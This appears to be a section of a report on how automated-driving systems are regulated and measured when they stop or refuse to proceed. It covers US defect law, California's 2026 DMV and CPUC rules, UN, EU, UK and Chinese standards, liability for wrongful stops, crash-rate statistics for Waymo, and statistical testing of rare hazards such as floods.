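The EU, the UK and China check vehicles before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards specifies when an ADS must stop. NHTSA therefore relies on safety-defect law, which dates from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966.

That law's definition of a defect includes defects in "performance", and it defines safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents. Software that drives a vehicle into floodwater can therefore qualify as a safety defect even if every component works as intended. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and remedy it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself. For the flood recall, NHTSA required Waymo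 to file eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones.

A company can respond to a recall by shrinking the ODD because the risk depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's weather limits could serve as an interim remedy for the flood recall because a car that stays off flood-prone roads cannot enter a flood there, even with faulty software. A smaller ODD means lost fares for a robotaxi company, but it is harder for private owners to accept because they lose something they paid for, such as a car that drives itself on motorways.

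Needless braking can be a defect too. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked too hard and other vehicles ran into them. It closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The law applies less easily to a car that blocks an ambulance, because the harm comes from delay and the car may not be in an accident.

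Congress has tried to write more specific rules. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required manufacturers to submit safety assessments, but the Senate did not pass it. No comparable bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The United States supported the UN's global regulation, but it has no force in the country until NHTSA adopts it through rulemaking.

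### California's rules of April 2026

California controls driverless cars through permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Under its 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in 2023, it had to negotiate with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The rules approved on 28 April 2026 let the DMV reduce a fleet's size, hours or ODD, or require a person in the car.

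The DMV used these powers in November 2026 to restrict Waymo's freeway driving, citing an "imminent hazard" without waiting for a collision. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

Police can now also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Zhou (2026) compared the notice to a ticket in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, but the California State Assembly notes that it carries no set penalty. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report its own violation.

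Emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the cars must leave or avoid it within two minutes. A car at 25 mph can travel about 0.8 miles in that time, so these orders are more useful for a fire that burns for hours than for the first minutes of a shooting. Companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

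The rules also require companies to report "immobilisations", including how long each car blocked a lane and whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Most of Waymo's long stops in the blackout would not have counted, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

### What the voluntary standards add

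ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera that works perfectly but cannot measure the depth of water. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the system's design or restrict its use, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has yet identified.

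UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Koopman led its development. The standard lists many hazards and design issues to consider, but sets no pass/fail criteria for driving performance. Companies must also track indicators that would show if part of the argument was wrong. For example, if a safety case includes the claim that cars never enter deep water, one car doing so disproves it.

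ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of standard 23793, classifies minimal risk manoeuvres and sets requirements and tests for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop in lane. Brettin and colleagues would not call a straight stop a minimal risk manoeuvre if it were made without any analysis of the surroundings. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a system needs a hierarchy of stopping conditions, because different failures leave it with different abilities.

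### A service area that floods

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to serve a district where several underpasses flood after storms. The rules would impose quite different requirements on it, or on a manufacturer selling automated cars there.

| Rules | What they would ask |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | On the separated roads it covers, request a takeover in unsuitable weather and stop for a blocked lane |
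| UN Regulation 185, once in force | Show in a safety case that the cars are at least as safe as a competent driver, and monitor them in service |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Set limits for conditions such as rain, and stop when a car reaches them |
| UK Act, once fully in force | Drive safely and legally in the places and circumstances the authorisation names |
| China's GB 44721-2026, from July 2027 | Match a competent, attentive driver, and pass a safety audit and independent tests |
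| US defect law | Nothing specific in advance; report and remedy a safety defect once the company identifies it |
| California's permit rules | Declare the ODD, and obey any exclusion zone or restriction |
| ISO 21448 | Treat standing water as a possible trigger for dangerous behaviour, and test the response |
| UL 4600 | Argue from evidence that the cars can handle or avoid floods, and track signs that the argument is wrong |
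| ISO 23793-1 | Show that a car can perform a straight or in-lane stop to the required standard |

None of these laws or standards would have guaranteed that the car in San Antonio stopped. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 address the fault most directly, because a team following them should have tested what the planner did after it detected water. An exclusion zone would have helped only if an official had known about the flood and issued the zone in time. The weather alerts in Atlanta had the same weakness.

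### Fixed rules or a careful-driver test?

Prescriptive rules specify what the car must do, such as stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, while outcome-based rules set a level of safety and leave the method to the manufacturer. The new UN rules are closer to the second kind. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafters told the UN forum the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The AAMVA (2026), which represents North American motor vehicle administrators, supports that choice.

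The main argument for regulating outcomes is that nobody can list every hazard in advance, and a fixed rule can be wrong in a case its drafters did not consider. For example, a rule to always stop after a takeover request goes unanswered would be dangerous on a rail crossing. Technology also changes faster than regulations, and the UN took about ten years to finish its rules.

Outcome-based rules are harder to check, partly because companies can interpret "careful" differently. A British proposal on the UN guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard of a competent and careful driver. It would accept different methods, so two companies could pass by different measures. An average can also hide a specific failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over the same distance careful drivers have 100 serious crashes, one of them in a flood,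 and a robotaxi fleet has 50, five of them in floods. The fleet would be twice as safe overall despite having five times as many serious crashes in floods.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, wants minimum government requirements. In its 2026 poll, cited by the California State Assembly, 61 percent of Americans said such requirements would address their concerns about driverless cars. The poll is only weak support for either fixed rules or outcomes, because the question did not ask people to choose between them. China's standard combines the two. SESEC reports that it uses the careful-driver test but adds clearer safety boundaries and test scenarios based on Chinese traffic.

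Fixed rules work best where the right action rarely varies and an inspector can easily check it, as with school buses or a 30-second limit for answering the fire service. The right stopping place varies too much for a fixed rule, so a careful-driver test is more suitable, provided that regulators assess floods, closures and emergency scenes separately and do not accept one overall crash rate.

### Who answers for a wrongful refusal?

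Approval rules and recalls do not compensate anyone who is hurt because a car stopped. In the United States, that person generally has to sue under state law, and could claim that the operator was careless or that the software was a defective product. Meeting a federal safety standard does not by itself protect a manufacturer from such a claim.

If another driver runs into the stopped car, courts often place much of the blame on that driver for following too closely or not looking. The company may share the blame if its car stopped for no good reason or in a place it could have avoided. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to California's DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the State Assembly, but that figure does not show how many followed a needless stop.

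British law makes it easier for an injured person to claim compensation. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes that the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is already in force. Under that Act, the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever is responsible, such as the manufacturer. The injured person must show that the vehicle caused the accident, but does not have to prove that its software was defective. Under the 2024 Act, the person in the driving seat will also be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, unless they ignore a takeover request past the time allowed for responding.

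The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but generally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

That link is hardest to prove when a stopped car delays an ambulance. Suppose a delay cuts patients' chance of survival from 60 to 50 percent. Of 100 such patients, 50 die, but 40 of them would have died anyway, so the chance that the delay caused any one of those deaths is 20 percent. That is below the "more likely than not" standard that US courts usually apply. Some states compensate people for a lost chance of survival, but mainly in medical cases. A fine for the blockage itself, such as California's penalty for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes, doesn't require proof that the delay harmed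 the patient.

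## How can one measure whether vehicles refuse at the right times?

By the usual measure of road safety, crashes per mile, Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers. The company's safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over that distance, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58.

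| Outcome | What counts | Waymo's estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | The police report records an incapacitating injury or a death | 95% (55 fewer crashes) |
| Airbag deployment | An airbag goes off in any vehicle involved | 82% (357 fewer) |
| Any injury | Anyone reports or alleges an injury, however minor | 82% (841 fewer) |

On 24 September, Waymo (2026) publicised the estimate of 841 prevented crashes. The figure for serious crashes is based on only three events. A standard 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so if 58 is the right benchmark, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent.

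Waymo derives its human-driver benchmark from police records of crashes in the counties where its cars drive, excluding crashes on freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the benchmark's injury rate upward because about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police.

The best independent check is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports and kept the 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent below that of human drivers, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

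Both analyses found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they used very different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who did not add unreported crashes or give extra weight to the busiest districts, put it at 1.27. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes even against the lower benchmark. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, which also lowers the chance of an injury.

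*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo on insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92 percent lower than for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent models, so newer cars do not explain the difference.

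These results apply only to Waymo, because other companies publish few or no mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but it compares the mix of crash types, so it cannot show how often crashes happen. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

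### What crash rates leave out

The flood in San Antonio swept away an empty car, and none of the 24 entries into closed lanes that Waymo counted in 2026 caused a collision, so none of these incidents count toward the three outcomes in the table. The closed lanes were also on freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes.

Crash data are even less useful for finding harm from blocked roads. Waymo counts a crash if another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not if nothing touches the Waymo, so the comparison would omit a crash in which a driver swerved around a stalled robotaxi and hit a cyclist. This exclusion is sound, since police records don't list untouched vehicles either. Crash data can also miss the harm from delaying an ambulance, because the delay may not involve a crash.

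Rear-end crashes could provide some evidence of needless stops. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40 percent less often than they did human-driven cars, with an uncertainty interval of 65 percent less to 3 percent more. Frequent needless braking would produce this pattern, but so would correct braking in front of inattentive drivers, and the two cannot be distinguished from crash counts.

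Rare conditions also have little effect on an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mile in 100,000 involves a flooded road, and that Waymo's cars are 1,000 times as likely to have a serious crash on such a mile as a human driver is on an ordinary one. About 2,700 of the 271.3 million miles would be flooded, and we would expect about 0.6 serious crashes on them, which is too few to detect in a total of three.

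### Measuring the decisions directly

To measure the rate of wrongful actions, an operator can count how often its cars enter a flood, a closure or the space beside a stopped school bus, and divide by how often they encounter one. The number of encounters can determine whether the rate rises or falls. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times in spring 2026 and 11 times in autumn. If they had encountered 2,600 closures in spring and 5,500 in autumn (hypothetical numbers), the rate would have fallen from 5 to 2 per 1,000. With 1,100 closures in autumn instead, it would have doubled to 10 per 1,000.

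Encounters with hazards are difficult to count because a car that classifies a closed lane as open does not record a closure. Its log therefore omits some of the cases that matter most. The operator needs outside records, such as road agencies' closure schedules or school bus positions, and people to review a random sample of video for hazards those records omit.

Needless stops can happen anywhere, so the number of wrongful refusals per mile is a more practical measure, but someone has to judge which stops were needless. Teoh and colleagues had a similar problem classifying crash reports, and settled each case by agreement between two of the three researchers or by discussion among all three. Reviewers could judge stops in the same way, asking whether a careful driver with the same view would have continued. They should not know how the event ended, because a stop looks wiser to someone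 who knows, for example, that the water was deep.

Hard-braking reports from California could help measure whether vehicles refuse at the right times. According to the California State Assembly, companies with testing permits must now report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, along with the type of object that triggered it. The braking must exceed 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slow the car by at least 3 metres per second, so a car that stopped for no reason at a moderate 3 metres per second squared would not appear in the data.

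Measures of harm should include how long vehicles block traffic, not just how often they stop. Waymo's 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the San Francisco blackout add up to at least 53 hours, though some of the cars were not blocking anyone. Averages can hide the worst cases. If 99 cars each block a lane for one minute and another blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes, the median is one minute and the mean is 1.4. Operators should also publish the longest blockages.

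The yearly share of help requests answered in time can also hide a short period of failure. If an operator answered 99.9 percent of a million requests within a minute, the 1,000 late answers could all fall on one evening. The share answered in time during the worst hour is more informative, and the time limit should depend on the kind of help requested.

Neither wrongful actions nor wrongful refusals are a safe measure alone, because a fleet could avoid all wrongful actions by never leaving the depot and all wrongful refusals by never stopping. In the invented example of 1,000 stretches of water, the less cautious cars made 6 wrongful actions and 10 wrongful refusals, while the more cautious cars made 1 wrongful action and 150 wrongful refusals. If entering deep water has a loss of 1,000 and a needless stop has a loss of 5, the total loss is 6,050 for the less cautious cars and 1,750 for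 the more cautious ones, so the more cautious cars do better. If each needless stop is on a fast road and has a loss of 50, the totals are 6,500 and 8,500, and the more cautious cars do worse.

Runwal and colleagues counted both missed hazards and false alarms in their 2026 test of a hazard detector. A test of the whole vehicle would also have to record what the planner did after each alarm.

### What California counts as a stoppage

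The nearest thing to an official count of refusals is California's record of "stoppage events". Before it existed, San Francisco had to rely on reports from the public and city workers. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cites almost 600 incidents of street interference gathered that way. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then set a definition in *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024). A stop has to meet three conditions:

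1. The car has come to a complete stop.
2. It cannot proceed without outside assistance, which includes remote advice as well as help at the scene.
3. The stop lasts at least 30 seconds to count in the fleet's monthly totals, or two minutes to require a report of its own.

Routine stops at red lights, for other road users or to pick up passengers do not count. But if a car stops at a red light and then cannot set off, timing starts from the moment it first stopped.

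The definition is a compromise between Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, which wanted to report only cars that staff had to retrieve in person, and San Francisco, which argued that every call for remote assistance could be informative. For each two-minute stop, companies must report where it happened, how long it lasted, how it ended, and whether the car blocked a lane, a junction, a fire station or emergency crews, or stood within 7.5 feet of rails. If staff went to the car, the company must also report when they set out and arrived.

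The condition that a car "cannot proceed" is the hardest to apply, because it depends on what would have happened without help. A car that receives advice after three minutes might have driven on by itself five seconds later. Waymo notes that settling this can take an expert review of the stop. In the first three months of 2025, companies had to report every two-minute stop whether or not the car needed help, so those counts can't be compared with later ones.

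A stoppage event can be a justified refusal. A car that waits for advice at the edge of deep water counts the same as one that waits behind an empty bag. However, a car that blocks an ambulance for 110 seconds appears only in the monthly totals. To measure wrongful refusals, the commission would need to judge whether each stop was justified, at least for a sample.

Companies must submit the data every quarter, but the public does not see all of it. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists redacted reports from Waymo for every quarter up to April to June 2026, with the company's confidentiality claims still under review. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that after the blackout, a lawyer for Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing "trade secret" concerns. Three weeks later Waymo released the number, 1,593, but it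 kept its confidentiality claim over the quarterly data, so outsiders cannot compare the blackout with an ordinary evening.

### How many clean encounters are enough?

A clean record is weak evidence when it is short. If a car fails in a proportion *p* of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* encounters falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* encounters without a failure is then about 3/*n*, the rule of thumb used earlier for navigation apps. To show that cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the floods they meet, an operator needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If there is one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n* and the operator needs about 4,700 encounters.

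Waymo's own data show how much the length of the record matters. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes in three of its five areas, so the company reports a 100 percent reduction in such crashes for each of those three.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit per million miles (3/*n*) | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
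| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there, while the Austin record is barely enough to support the same conclusion for that city. In Atlanta, the limit is above the benchmark, so cars that are no safer than human drivers could have produced the same perfect record.

The rule also holds only if encounters are independent, and in a fleet they rarely are. If 3,000 clean encounters came from 60 storms, with 50 cars meeting the same few floods in each, they could be equivalent to little more than 60 independent encounters, and the upper limit would be close to 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

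Only some hazards are common enough to test this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 4,000 cars meets a stopped school bus once a week and impassable water once in five years. The fleet would meet school buses 3,000 times in less than a week, but it would take almost four years to meet impassable water 3,000 times.

#### Why new software partly resets the count

An operator will change its software many times over four years, and a clean record from one version may not apply to the next. Waymo's school bus fault, for example, came with a software update. But a change to the passenger screen should leave almost all of the earlier evidence valid.

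An operator can give encounters from the old version less weight than those from the new one. Suppose it has 3,000 clean encounters from the old version and 500 from the new one. The upper limit is 0.09 percent if the old encounters count fully, 0.15 percent (3/2,000) if they count half, and 0.6 percent if they don't count at all. The weight is a judgement, and engineers should choose it before they know the new results.

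Waymo combines all its software releases in its crash comparison because smaller groups would give less certain results. This is reasonable for estimating the average effect of its service so far, but it provides less assurance about a version released last week. For new versions, Waymo relies on a separate review before release.

### Testing before the road does

Since floods are too rare to wait for, engineers have to create them or reuse the ones they have recorded.

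| Method | Floods | Work zones | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of depths, speeds and road layouts | Any arrangement of cones, workers and merging traffic | Simulated water and drivers may not behave like real ones |
| Closed course | Real sensors at a pool of known depth | Real cones at freeway spacing, with dummies for workers | Few runs, and little variety |
| Replay of logged drives | Real water and rain that the fleet has met | Real closures, including those that cars wrongly entered | The recording cannot respond to a new decision |
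| Staged deployment | Real outcomes, if the limits allow wet roads | Real outcomes, on a few roads first | The public shares the risk |

Simulation is well suited to testing for the kind of failure that happened in San Antonio. Engineers can bypass the cameras, input an 8 percent probability of deep water directly to the planner, and check whether the car stops on a 25 mph street and on a 40 mph road. This test could expose a planner that slows the car but never stops it, and it doesn't require realistic images of water. It would not show whether the car can detect a flood from its camera images.

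Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo could reconstruct these crashes because they were already on record, but nobody can simulate a hazard that nobody has thought of. Even 3,000 simulated floods without a failure support the 3/*n* limit on the failure rate only for floods like the simulated ones.

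On a closed course, engineers can test a vehicle in real water of known depth. Sixty runs without a failure would put an upper limit of about 5 percent on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, if the runs were independent. But sixty runs at the same clear, still pool are closer to one test repeated, so it would be better to vary the mud, light, slope and current.

Replay runs new software on recorded sensor data from past drives. Engineers could use the 24 closed-lane entries to check whether an update now recognises each closure. They could also replay drives on ordinary wet roads to count needless stops. The recording often shows which stops are needless, since a stop was probably unnecessary if the car and the traffic around it originally crossed without trouble.

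A replayed recording no longer matches what the car would sense once the new software makes a different choice from the old version. If the new software brakes where the old version drove on, for example, the recorded drivers behind do not react. Replay can therefore show that a car would have begun to stop, but not whether another vehicle would have hit it. The recordings are also biased, because a fleet that avoids flood-prone roads in storms collects few recordings of floods.

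Staged deployment tests the whole system in real traffic but limits the number of cars, roads or conditions. California now requires 50,000 miles with a test driver before a company can get a driverless permit for an ordinary car. If no serious crash occurs in that distance, the 3/*n* limit on the serious crash rate is 60 per million miles, almost 300 times Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21. This driving may reveal common faults, but it cannot establish that serious crashes are rare, and a company could complete it without encountering a flood.

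Test drivers' interventions could supply some of the missing evidence, but California has ended its disengagement reports, which included cases where a driver took over because safety required it. Companies must now report takeovers in response to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction. A takeover just before a car enters a coned-off lane may not have to be reported if every part was working as designed.

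A better test for moving from one stage to the next would count encounters as well as miles. Before a company extended its service to freeways, for example, a regulator could require 300 varied closures with a test driver on board, and count every necessary takeover as a failure. If there were no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 percent. That would still allow up to 10 wrongful entries in every 1,000 closures, so the first driverless stage should use few cars and avoid closures the operator knows about. After a relevant software change, the company could replay the recorded closures and repeat a smaller number on the road.
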